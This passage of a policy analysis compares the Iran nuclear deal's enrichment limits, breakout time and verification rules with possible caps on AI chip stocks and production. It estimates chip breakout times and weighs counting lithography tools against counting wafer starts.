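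The table compares the programme before, during and after the period of compliance. Most of the figures come from IAEA and US government statements that Ford cites. The weight of 60% uranium in June 2025 is an IAEA figure reported in Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. The total for that month comes from New Lines Magazine's *There Is No Iran Nuclear Deal and There May Never Be* (2026), which gives 11 tons, apparently US tons, or about 10 tonnes.

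| Date | Enriched uranium | Centrifuges | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2013 | About 9,700 kg at up to 5% and 370 kg at up to 20% | More than 18,000 IR-1s and 1,300 advanced machines installed | Two to three months |
| January 2016 to mid-2019 | Up to 300 kg at 3.67% | 5,060 IR-1s enriching | About twelve months |
| May 2024 | More than 6,200 kg, including 751 kg at 20% and 142 kg at 60% | 62 cascades operating at three plants | About 12 days (US officials, early 2023) |
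| June 2025 | About 10 tonnes, including 440.9 kg at 60% | Three plants known to be operating | A week or less, by the formula |

In May 2024, Iran's uranium stockpile was about thirty times the deal's limit. Iran was running twice as many cascades as the deal had allowed, many of them with more powerful centrifuges. Albright's group calculated in early 2024 that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium in a month for seven bombs.

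The 60% uranium mattered more than the extra centrifuges. By the formula in the previous section, and assuming tails of 3.67% uranium-235, one bomb's worth takes about 43 kg of uranium at 60% and only 90 SWU. The 5,060 IR-1s that the deal permitted could do that work in about a week. Under the deal's limits on stock and enrichment level, the same machines needed more than ten months. The 60% stockpile would therefore have removed nearly all the warning time even if Iran had never installed another centrifuge.

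### The strikes and the return of UN sanctions

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant to the IAEA, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined in. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, citing security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks (Xinhua, *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances*, 2026).

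Britain, France and Germany then turned to snapback, the procedure for restoring the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted. A party to the deal could notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or they would return automatically. Russia and China could normally veto new sanctions, but they could not stop the old ones from returning, because a veto could only block the resolution that kept them lifted.

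The United States had already tried to use the procedure in 2020. Most governments objected that a country that had left the deal could no longer invoke it. Ford thinks the American legal argument was probably stronger, because the Security Council's resolution listed the United States as a participant and nobody had amended it. The three European governments were still in the deal, so they did not face this objection. They invoked the procedure on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their power to do so expired, and the sanctions returned a month later. On 18 October, the day the Council's resolution was due to end, Iran declared the deal and all its restrictions over.

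### The 2026 war and the memorandum

The United States and Iran were negotiating a new agreement when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil exports. The war also damaged nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) judges that the war did not fundamentally change the state of the nuclear programme, because important materials and technology had survived the strikes of 2025.

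Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire in April, and on 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a 14-paragraph memorandum. Iran reaffirmed that it would not procure or develop nuclear weapons. The two sides agreed to settle what should happen to the enriched uranium, with dilution in Iran under IAEA supervision as the minimum. They left enrichment to a final agreement, to be negotiated within 60 days unless both sides agreed to extend the talks. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) sets out these terms.

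The memorandum set no numerical limits on any part of Iran's programme. It had no enrichment limit, centrifuge cap or inspection arrangements, according to IntelliNews' *Deal or no deal?* (2026), which contrasts its page and a half with the 159 pages of the 2015 deal. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the memorandum required Iran to admit inspectors, but Tehran insisted that the main sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

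Fighting resumed about two weeks after the two sides announced the memorandum. On 8 July Trump said he believed the memorandum "is over", according to Ammon News' *Trump says Memorandum of Understanding with Iran 'is over'* (2026). American and Iranian officials had further contacts in September. But on 12 November Trump said that the United States did not need a deal, and he moved his vice-president, JD Vance, from the Iran talks to domestic matters, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

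### What inspectors know now

Iran must still accept some inspections despite the collapse of the 2015 deal because, as a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it has a separate safeguards agreement that requires it to account for its nuclear material. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of that agreement in June 2026, and on 9 September it voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. A similar report in 2006 led to the first UN sanctions on Iran. This time Russia and China voted against, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely because both can veto it.

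On 13 November the IAEA told its members that it still had no access to the bombed sites. By the agency's last estimate, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The agency has checked none of it since June 2025, though its guidelines call for checking such material every month. Its only inspection in the latest quarter was in September, at the undamaged power reactor at Bushehr. Naharnet reports that Iran told the agency it could not discuss a return to normal inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. Iran also said it would resume full cooperation when conditions allowed.

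The agency knows even less about the enrichment plant at Isfahan. It "does not know" the plant's exact location, whether it contains nuclear material or what state it is in, according to the confidential document quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex there. Iran probably stores much of its uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in the same complex, and the IAEA has noted regular vehicle traffic at the entrance. The Arms Control Association presumes that inspectors fear Iran is moving some of this uranium to the plant.

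Even a small plant would make the fear reasonable. A single cascade of 170 advanced centrifuges, each delivering 5 SWU a year, could turn 43 kg of the 60% uranium into one bomb's worth in under six weeks. Nobody outside Iran is known to have determined whether the Isfahan plant has any working centrifuges. The six-week figure therefore illustrates the danger and is not an estimate of Iran's current breakout time, which can't be reliably estimated without inspections.

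In December, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country and that Iran's leader had not authorised talks, according to Iranian state media (PressTV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026). He expected Iran's own experts to rebuild the damaged installations.

### Did the limits fail, or the bargain?

Supporters of the deal argue that the caps worked until the United States withdrew. The Arms Control Association calls the deal effective and verifiable and stresses that Trump withdrew despite Iran's compliance. The best evidence for this view is that Iran kept to the main limits for a year after the withdrawal in May 2018, even though it had lost much of the economic benefit, while it waited to see what the Europeans could offer. If Iran had been looking for an excuse to expand enrichment, it could have used the American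 withdrawal at once.

However, that evidence covers less than three and a half years, when compliance was easiest for Iran because it had just received sanctions relief and could expect to expand enrichment legally later. The record also provides little evidence about secret work. No one has shown that Iran ran a hidden enrichment plant between 2016 and 2019, but inspectors can confirm the number of centrifuges at Natanz much more easily than they can rule out centrifuges elsewhere.

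Ford takes the opposing view that the caps only postponed the problem. In his account, the other parties gave up their nuclear sanctions for good in exchange for temporary limits, after which Iran could build as large an enrichment industry as it liked. He even sees an advantage in the early American exit, because Iran expanded enrichment while other governments could still use snapback. Had everyone complied, the expansion would have come after snapback expired.

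Ford's criticism of the expiry dates is serious, but events since 2018 do not support his defence of the withdrawal. Under the deal's timetable, the limits of 300 kg and 3.67% would have lasted until January 2031, but Iran had reached 60% a decade before that. Ford accepts that the withdrawal brought on the crisis much sooner, and he hoped that snapback, or the threat of it, would lead to a stronger agreement. European governments triggered snapback in 2025, and more than a year later there is no agreement. This isn't a clean test of his proposal, because the bombing came first and changed what Iran was willing to discuss.

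The expiry dates were a weakness in the design of the limits, and they gave the United States its main argument for leaving. Longer limits probably would not have kept it in, since Trump was hostile to the deal during his first campaign and nine of the demands on Pompeo's list had little to do with enrichment. The second weakness was enforcement. Any other party could start the process that restored UN sanctions if Iran cheated, but Iran had no comparable remedy if the United States stopped delivering sanctions relief. The Europeans could do little to replace what Iran had lost, as INSTEX showed, so Iran's main remaining form of pressure was to break the limits.

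A cap on chip production would have the same weakness if a country accepted it in return for something another government could withdraw, such as access to chipmaking equipment. The United States reversed its side of the Iran deal with a presidential decision, but Iran needed much longer to reverse its own because it had to reinstall machines and enrich uranium again. Iran's breakout time was still three to six months in June 2020, two years after the American withdrawal, and fell to about 12 days only in early 2023. The limits thus still provided some warning after the political agreement behind them had failed, and governments had several years to negotiate a replacement, though they did not reach one.

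## What would breakout time mean for AI chips?

For uranium, breakout time ends when a state has enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. For chips, it would end when a country has enough computing power for something an agreement prohibits, such as a very large training run. No known source gives a formula for this chip breakout time, but a simple one follows from the definition:

T = R + (C − S) / P

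C is the computing power that the prohibited use requires. S is the stock of chips the country could already use for it, and P is the rate at which its fabs could add more at full speed. R is the ramp-up time, the delay between breaking the cap and using the first extra chips. If S is at least as large as C, the country needs no new chips and its breakout time is zero.

Even a fab with idle tools would need several months to ramp up. A wafer spends 14 to 20 weeks in an advanced process, and the chips then go through packaging, testing and installation. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it took only weeks, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI hardware. The examples below assume a ramp-up of five months. A country that first had to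 obtain lithography tools would need much longer.

### A training run of 10²⁷ operations

Engineers measure the size of an AI training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. Suppose an agreement prohibits runs of 10²⁷ operations, twice as many, and a country wants to complete one in 100 days.

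A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run needs about 1.16 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, is rated at 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Chips in a large cluster run slower than that because they spend much of their time waiting for data. If they reach 40% of the rated speed, or 396 trillion operations a second, the country needs about 290,000 H100s.

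The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which many developers now use. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% of the rated speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Under those assumptions, about 117,000 chips would be enough. The threshold matters far more. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and a run of that size needs only about 290 H100s for 100 days at the slower speed.

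### The world's stock and output

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can perform 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100 counts as 2.3. By this measure, chipmakers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2025, 16 million three months later and 20 million by the end of the year, an increase of about 4 million a quarter.

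Quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that rate held, the total reached about 31 million by mid-2026, and chipmakers added another 8 million in the third quarter. Other Epoch AI figures fit these extrapolations. Epoch AI found that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which also gives 31 million if applied to the mid-2025 figure. It also estimates that Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026.

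Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chip types could be about 1.5 times too high or too low. They also include chips that have been delivered but not yet installed, and don't account for retired ones. None of this changes the conclusion for the example, because the run needs less than 1% of the world's stock, and at the late-2026 rate the industry makes enough chips for it in three or four days.

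### Why a production cap alone gives no warning

Some companies already have more than enough chips for the example run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly six times what the run needs. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000. China has acquired about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, including chips it makes itself, compared with 72% for the United States. China's share would be roughly 3 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, ten times what the run needs.

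For any country in this position, chip breakout time is zero. A production cap reduces P, but P has no effect when S is already larger than C, so even stopping production completely would give no warning. The government could seize data centres or order their owners to switch from serving customers to training. It would need to approach only a few owners, because five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Most of these chips are also not used for frontier AI. The five best-equipped AI developers probably had less than half of the world's working total, and the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller models and the like.

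Waiting for old chips to fail would take too long. If production stopped completely and half the remaining chips failed every three years, the world's stock would still exceed 290,000 H100-equivalents two decades later. Scher and colleagues raise a related problem with monitoring only new chips. New chips may soon outnumber old ones, they argue, but the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

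A production cap could still delay training runs that are too large for today's stock of chips. Completing a run of 10²⁸ operations in 100 days would take 2.9 million H100s, about as many as China has. A run of 10²⁹ would take 29 million, nearly the world's stock in mid-2026. The computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace training runs would grow from the size of Grok 4's to 10²⁹ operations in a little over three years. A cap set now could delay a run of that size for much longer, but it would not delay a run of 10²⁷.

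An agreement would have to bring each country's usable stock below 290,000 H100-equivalents before it could give any warning of the smaller run. The table applies the formula to a country that has accepted such a limit. The figures are illustrations, not published estimates.

| Usable stock (H100-equivalents) | Full-speed output a month | Chip breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 or more | Any | None |
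| 200,000 | 20,000 | 9.5 months |
| 50,000 | 20,000 | 17 months |
| None | 20,000 | 19.5 months |
| None | 41,000 | 12 months |
| None | 2.7 million (the whole industry in late 2026) | 5 months |

Even a country with no usable chips would therefore give a year's warning only if its fabs could make no more than about 41,000 H100-equivalents a month, or 1.5% of the world's current output. The ceiling would be lower for a country that kept some chips. P is what the fabs could make after the country broke the agreement, so a large fab running slowly to comply with an output limit would not meet this condition.

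The formula also has a weakness that the uranium calculation does not. A state with half the uranium needed for a bomb can't build one, but a country with half the chips can still do the training run, only more slowly. The example run takes about 29 million chip-days, so 200,000 chips could finish it in under five months, and the country would have no reason to wait nine and a half months for the rest. With 50,000 chips, it would need about 19 months. A small stock therefore delays a prohibited run without preventing it, so inspectors would need to be able to detect slow runs as well as fast ones.

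### The 300 kg rule and its exemption

The Iran deal had to solve a similar problem, because Iran needed enriched uranium for reactors but could also have used it to shorten its breakout time. Under the annex that the EEAS published, Iran had to dilute any reactor-grade uranium above the 300 kg limit to natural levels or sell it abroad for natural uranium. Iran could make uranium oxide enriched to between 5% and 20% into fuel plates for its research reactor, send it abroad or dilute it to 3.67% or less.

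Whether finished fuel counted toward the 300 kg limit depended on where it came from. Russian-made fuel for Russian-supplied reactors did not count, and neither did other foreign fuel once its supplier and the Iranian authorities had certified it. Fuel made in Iran counted unless a technical working group of the Joint Commission agreed that Iran could not readily turn it back into gas. The annex suggests that fuel could qualify if it contained impurities or was in a chemical form that Iran would have to dissolve and purify before converting it. For 15 years, Iran also could not build or operate a plant that turned fuel plates or scrap back into gas.

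The annex controlled new supplies of uranium enriched to 19.75% even more tightly. If Iran could not buy fuel for the research reactor, the other parties would provide this uranium in batches of about 5 kg. They would send each new batch only after the IAEA had verified that Iran had mixed the previous one with aluminium to make fuel or made it into targets for producing medical isotopes.

These rules treated uranium according to how much work Iran would need to do before enriching it further. Applied to chips, the same principle would count each item according to how soon a country could use it for a prohibited run. No existing agreement has such a rule. The treatments below are inferred from the Iran deal, except the rule for broken chips, which comes from Scher and colleagues.

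| Item | What it still needs | Treatment under a stock limit |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips outside monitored sites | Servers, power and a fast network | Count in full |
| Unpackaged processors | Memory and packaging | Count as the chips they would become |
| Stored high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Processors and packaging | Separate limit, in gigabytes |
| Chips in monitored data centres | Often nothing | Exempt only if slow to convert to training |
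| Broken or surplus chips | Possibly repair | Count until inspectors certify their destruction |

Packaging and HBM held back AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, rather than the supply of unpackaged processors, known as dies, even though making dies is the most advanced step. A country that stockpiled dies would still have to package them and add HBM, while stockpiling HBM would remove one of the bottlenecks in advance. A limit on finished chips alone would not cover either stockpile. Scher and colleagues would monitor HBM production as well as processor production, and they count memory when deciding whether a cluster is large enough to monitor. They give 1,280 gigabytes of memory for 16 H100s, or 80 each, so the example would need about 23 million gigabytes.

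Chips in monitored data centres are harder to classify. Like reactor fuel, they have an approved civilian use and inspectors can watch them, but they could be diverted faster. Making uranium into fuel changes it physically, and Iran would have to reverse that change after expelling the inspectors. Monitoring doesn't change a chip, so a data centre could start a prohibited run almost at once if the inspectors left.

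An exemption modelled on the deal would therefore need a physical obstacle. Scher and colleagues mention slow connections between chips, since training with the methods of 2025 needs much faster ones than running a finished model does. A data centre with only slow cables could serve customers but could not train a large model efficiently. The time needed to replace the cables would count as warning, provided the country had no fast ones in storage. Controls built into the chips might eventually work better. Scher and colleagues expect these to need another two to five years of development to withstand a state that cheats secretly and fears being caught. A state that had openly left the agreement would have less to fear and could attack the controls without hiding it.

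Another possibility is to keep the chips abroad and rent their computing power to the country, much as Iran could exchange its excess uranium for natural uranium. This could work for a smaller country, but it is hard to imagine between the United States and China, because whichever hosted the chips could seize them.

The deal also gives some idea of how low the limit might have to be. Iran's 300 kg would have yielded a little over a quarter of the weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The same fraction of the example's requirement is nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents. To get down to that level, China would have to give up about 97% of its usable chips and the United States more than 99%. Iran gave up 98% of its enriched uranium. It could dilute uranium or exchange it for natural uranium, but chips can't be diluted, so each country would have to destroy its excess, send it abroad or make it unusable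 for training. Governments are unlikely to destroy chips or send them abroad on this scale, so a stock limit would depend on making them unusable for training.

### How much warning would be enough?

The Iran deal's one-year target was meant to leave time to detect a breakout and respond. Writers on AI disagree about whether a similar target makes sense for computing power.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes enrichment capacity as the key determinant of nuclear breakout time, and therefore a central concern of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The paper compares AI chips to centrifuges, so the corresponding capacity would be the chips already installed, which a production cap leaves untouched. The paper also notes a limit to the comparison. Knowing how to design a bomb is often not enough to build one, because a state still needs the uranium.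 But once someone publishes or steals a trained model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, others can run the model with far less computing power than its developer needed to train it. A country with a stolen model could then skip the training run, and the computing power in the formula would be only what it needed to use or adapt the model.

A September 2026 proposal to pause AI development uses the Iran deal's method but aims for two to three years of warning. The warning time is how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from permitted AI systems to gravely dangerous ones. The longer target is partly a margin for error. If the true figure were a third of the estimate, governments would still have a year. The target also allows for the possibility that progress speeds up as AI systems help build their successors. Regulators could lengthen the time by restricting chips,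 deleting the most capable models, or both.

There is a good case for a wide margin, since nobody can calculate progress in AI as precisely as separative work. But it would be hard to achieve by limiting chips alone. Under the formula, a country with no usable stock of chips would have two years' breakout time only if its fabs could make no more than about 15,000 H100-equivalents a month, around 0.6% of world output. Much of the time would have to come from the proposal's other measure, restricting which models a team could start from.

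Brundage doubts that anyone can yet give a figure for breakout time. He thinks some specific but important changes could conceivably take hours, minutes or even seconds, while the most dangerous activities might take months or more. He gives the example of a company disabling a safety feature that was slowing its attempt to automate AI research, which inspectors could easily miss. This would require no new chips. Chip breakout time therefore measures at most one part of the warning time, the time needed to obtain hardware, and that part is zero for countries that already have the hardware.

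Scher and colleagues accept short breakout times so that AI chips can stay in use, and rely on monitoring and enforcement instead. Other countries could monitor the chips at declared sites and disable them if necessary, which might deter a country from trying to break out. Hiding enough chips elsewhere would also be difficult. They think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a country would need to spread the example's 290,000 across about 30 smaller sites to have a good chance of avoiding detection.

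This is a reasonable answer to secret cheating, but it leaves little time to deal with a country that breaks the agreement openly. If such a country could use 700,000 H100s at one site, it would finish the example run in about six weeks, whereas the Iran deal's procedure for restoring sanctions took about two months. A plan that kept the chips would need governments to agree on a response in advance and be able to carry it out within days. Destroying the chips but not the fabs would add only the time the fabs needed to replace them, which by the formula could be as little as five months. Governments would have years to decide only if the agreement also dismantled the fabs, which would mean giving up all other uses of AI chips.

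### Could better algorithms shorten the time?

Uranium limits could stay the same for years because the amount needed for a bomb changes little, but the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as researchers find more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a result that needs 290,000 H100s today would need about 97,000 in a year and 32,000 in two. In about nine years it would need only 16, the largest cluster that their draft would leave unmonitored.

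Breakout time falls even faster. The country in the earlier table with 50,000 usable chips and fabs that can make 20,000 a month now has a breakout time of 17 months. After a year of progress in algorithms, that would fall to a little over seven months, and after about 19 months it would reach zero, without the country adding a chip or breaking any limit. A single discovery could cause much of this drop at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations required by a factor of about seven, according to the same estimate.

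The trend might slow under an agreement. Researchers test new methods by running them on chips, so a tight limit on computing power would probably slow their progress. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also ban or control research into more efficient training, and they believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work. But research is much harder to monitor than a fab, and a leaked method would be available to everyone. Even if these measures halved the rate of progress, so that the threefold drop took two years, the country in the example would reach zero in a little over three years.

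The objection therefore holds against any limit that fixes the number of chips for a decade, as the Iran deal fixed the number of centrifuges. It is weaker against limits that governments can tighten. If progress continued at its historical rate, governments would have to cut both usable stocks and full-speed capacity by two thirds every year to keep breakout time constant. The draft lets its director-general lower the thresholds for training runs and unmonitored clusters immediately, for up to 30 days, when delay would pose a security risk. The director-general has no such power over production limits, and each change to them would need the agreement of both the United States and China.

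## Should a cap count lithography tools, wafer starts or finished chips?

A cap on chip production needs a unit that inspectors can count and factory owners can't easily get around. The Iran deal first limited the number of centrifuges of one type, the simplest unit available, and would later have switched to measured enrichment capacity. Chipmaking tools improve so quickly that a chip agreement would probably have to measure capacity from the start.

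### How the deal counted centrifuges

A limit of 5,060 centrifuges means little unless the parties agree on what counts as a centrifuge. The annex published by the EEAS required all 5,060 to be IR-1s, in their existing cascades, in parts of the Natanz plant that were already running. The parties also had to agree on a template for describing eight centrifuge types before the deal took effect. This presumably made it harder for Iran to install a better centrifuge under an older model's name.

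Centrifuges often break, so the annex also had rules for replacing them. Iran could replace a failed IR-1 only with another IR-1, one for one, and the IAEA had to confirm the failure before Iran removed the machine. Replacements came from the thousands of IR-1s in storage. Iran could make new ones only if that store fell to 500, no faster than the average monthly rate at which its machines failed, and could not use this production to build up more than 500 spares. Without these rules, Iran could have upgraded the plant or built up a reserve while claiming to make repairs.

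### How the parties planned to measure SWU

A cap on the number of machines works only while the machines are all alike. Iran planned to install IR-2m or IR-4 centrifuges from year 11, and each does the work of several IR-1s. Two days before the deal took effect, the Joint Commission agreed on a way to compare the models, set out in EEAS's *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution* (2016).

The procedure rated the IR-1 at 1.0 SWU a year, "based on historic experience". That was the top of the American range and well above Iran's figure of 0.66. Iran and the IAEA would measure the newer machines in a working cascade at the start of year 11, and again every eight months until the end of year 13. The first result would determine how many more cascades Iran could install.

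For each test, the IAEA would pick a cascade at random. Iran would feed it natural uranium and run it at the speed, gas flow and temperature Iran had declared. After nine hours at a constant flow, Iran would collect all the output for the next three hours. Both sides would weigh the product and the tails, then each would analyse half of the samples. The calculation would use these weights and concentrations to find the separative work done in the three hours, scale it up to a year and divide it by the number of centrifuges.

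Iran had a reason to make its machines look weak, because a lower result would have allowed it to install more of them. The IAEA would check that every centrifuge was running at the declared speed and that the cascade was laid out as it would be for normal production. Iran also had to repeat the measurement with gas flows 15% above and below the declared one, which would probably have shown whether it had declared an unusually poor setting. If Iran and the IAEA got different results and could not resolve the difference, the IAEA would refer it to the Joint Commission.

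The switch never happened, because Iran declared the deal over three months before Year 11 would have begun in January 2026. But the parties had agreed on a procedure, only three pages long, for converting different machines into one unit.

### From a lithography tool to a chip

A similar conversion for chips has two steps:

Wafer starts a month = wafers per hour × hours × availability ÷ exposures per wafer

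Chips a month = wafer starts × dies per wafer × yield

An exposure is one pass of a wafer through the tool. Availability is the share of time the tool is ready to work, and yield is the share of dies that function.

As a rough estimate, one EUV lithography tool can support production of about 270,000 processors the size of an H100 each month. ASML's *Strategic report* says its standard EUV tool, the NXE:3800E, processes 230 wafers an hour. The other inputs are round assumptions. With 90% availability in a 730-hour month, the tool can make about 151,000 exposures. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, that is enough for about 7,600 wafers a month, with other lithography tools printing the coarser layers. About 60 of these processors fit on a 12-inch wafer, and if 60% of them work, each wafer yields 36.

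Real output would be lower, because throughput ratings assume a certain dose of light and layers that need a higher dose take longer to print. But even half the rated output would be far above the previous section's ceiling of about 41,000 H100-equivalents a month, which gave a year's warning for a country with no usable chips. That ceiling is about 1,140 wafers a month, or 15% of what this one tool can process.

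By the same arithmetic, making the AI industry's entire output in late 2026, about 2.7 million H100-equivalents a month, would take only about ten of these tools. Accounting for newer dies, which each count for more than one H100, would lower that number, while slower printing in practice would raise it.

Far more EUV tools than that are in use. ASML shipped 48 in 2025, according to OC3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments to meet memory demand* (2026). In its July results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 standard EUV tools and 130 immersion tools. Those two years add more than 110 EUV tools to an installed base that has grown since 2018, when ASML shipped the first one meant for mass production. AI processors therefore probably occupy only a small share of the world's EUV tools. The rest print memory and processors for phones and computers.

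### Counting lithography tools

Lithography tools are the closest equivalent to centrifuges for a cap to count. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, puts the price of an EUV tool at $150 million to $400 million. Only ASML makes these tools, and each contains more than 100,000 parts. A country that broke a cap on them could not quickly buy or build more.

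A simple tool count doesn't account for tools getting faster. The table applies the formula to successive models, with every other input unchanged. The future speeds come from *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, and the launch speed of the 3800E from *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond*, both published by Tom's Hardware.

| EUV tool | Wafers an hour | Wafer starts a month | H100-sized processors a month |
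|---|---|---|---|
| 3600D | 160 | 5,300 | 190,000 |
| 3800E at launch | 195 | 6,400 | 230,000 |
| 3800E now | 230 | 7,600 | 270,000 |
| 3800F, expected about 2027 | 260 | 8,500 | 310,000 |
| 4200H, planned | 330 | 10,800 | 390,000 |
| 4600, planned | 400 | 13,100 | 470,000 |

A fab that replaced each 3600D with a current 3800E would have the same number of tools but 44% more EUV capacity. Heise's *EUV Lithography* forecasts that a stronger light source will bring speeds to 330 wafers an hour by 2030, which would raise capacity by roughly the same percentage again.

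ASML has forecast faster growth in new EUV capacity than in the number of EUV tools. It expected customers to add about 30% more EUV capacity in 2025 than in 2024 while buying about the same number of machines, according to AllMind's *ASML Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). On the company's July 2026 call with investors, its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that making 30% more EUV tools in 2027 than in 2026, as ASML plans to do, would equate to about 45% more wafer capacity, according to StatementDog's transcript, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

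Owners can also speed up the tools they already have. The 3800E became 18% faster between its launch and its current version, under the same name. In an interview that ASML (2026) released with its July results, Dassen said much of the upgrade business was "software led" and took little machine time. An inspector who counted tools before and after such an upgrade would get the same number. Chipmakers have good reason to buy upgrades, because ASML does not expect its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 to meet demand, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

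The deal's like-for-like replacement rule would not work for long either. Iran had thousands of spare IR-1s to use as replacements, but ASML expected to sell nearly all its remaining 3600Ds by the end of 2026. A fab that lost one after that would have to find a used machine or install a faster model. ASML sold only 17 used lithography systems of all kinds in the first half of 2026.

An agreement could deal with this by capping total throughput. A fab with 100 of the 3600Ds can process 16,000 wafers an hour, and a cap at that level would allow only 69 of the current 3800Es. But wafers per hour would understate the capacity of the newest kind of EUV tool, called High-NA, which prints finer patterns. It reached 135 wafers an hour in acceptance tests, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end*. That is slower than the 3600D, but one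 High-NA exposure can replace several on an ordinary EUV tool. The cap would need to measure how many finished wafers a set of tools could produce on a given process, as the SWU procedure measured the output of a whole cascade.

### The problem of immersion tools

A cap on EUV tools alone would miss the chips that China makes without them. ASML is not allowed to sell EUV tools or its best DUV tools there, but Sterling and Vifflin explain in *ASML raises 2026 forecast expands capacity AI chip demand* that the DUV machines it does sell there can make relatively advanced chips. Chinese fabs do this by exposing the finest layers several times. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that this takes one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC needs with EUV.

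Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese companies bought close to 90 suitable immersion tools from ASML in 2024. Running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour, each tool could make up to 2.4 million passes a year. A 7-nanometre processor takes more than 80 lithography steps, and an immersion tool has to repeat the dozen most critical layers two to four times. If immersion tools did every step, the 90 machines could process about two million wafers a year. Their figure of "several million" makes sense only if simpler tools print many of the coarser layers.

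Their report argues for tighter export controls, so they have a reason to emphasise how much these machines can do. Even so, the lower figure is far more than China needs for its current AI chips. Huawei aims to obtain 1.6 million processor dies in 2026. Fedasiuk and Torres give 20% as a low estimate of the yield of China's 5-nanometre process, which corresponds to 12 good dies per wafer. At that yield, fewer than ten immersion tools could print all 1.6 million. These figures are upper limits on the tools' output, and fabs have other bottlenecks, but a cap on immersion tools would probably have to be very low to restrain AI chip production.

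Such a low cap on lithography tools would also greatly disrupt the production of other chips. Chinese fabs use DUV tools to make chips for electrical grids, computers and phones as well as for AI. Memory makers need both DUV and EUV tools, and memory accounted for 49% of ASML's system sales in the second quarter of 2026.

Fedasiuk and Torres want export controls to define tools by measurable features, such as wavelength, lens aperture and the accuracy with which a tool aligns successive layers, because a buyer may declare one process and use another. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, for example, has tried a tool designed for 28-nanometre chips on 7-nanometre production. The same rule would be useful for deciding which tools a cap should cover. Definitions based on performance would serve the same purpose for lithography tools as the deal's template was meant to serve for centrifuges.

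The deal's rule on cascade layout has no obvious equivalent in a fab. A production line that makes phone processors can switch to AI processors by changing the masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern, without rearranging the machines.

### Counting wafer starts

Counting wafer starts avoids most of the problem of faster tools, because the count rises with a fab's output whatever machines it uses. Estimates based on lithography tools have to guess at exposures per wafer and tool availability, but a fab's owner knows how many wafers enter production. Wafer starts also cover EUV and immersion production equally.

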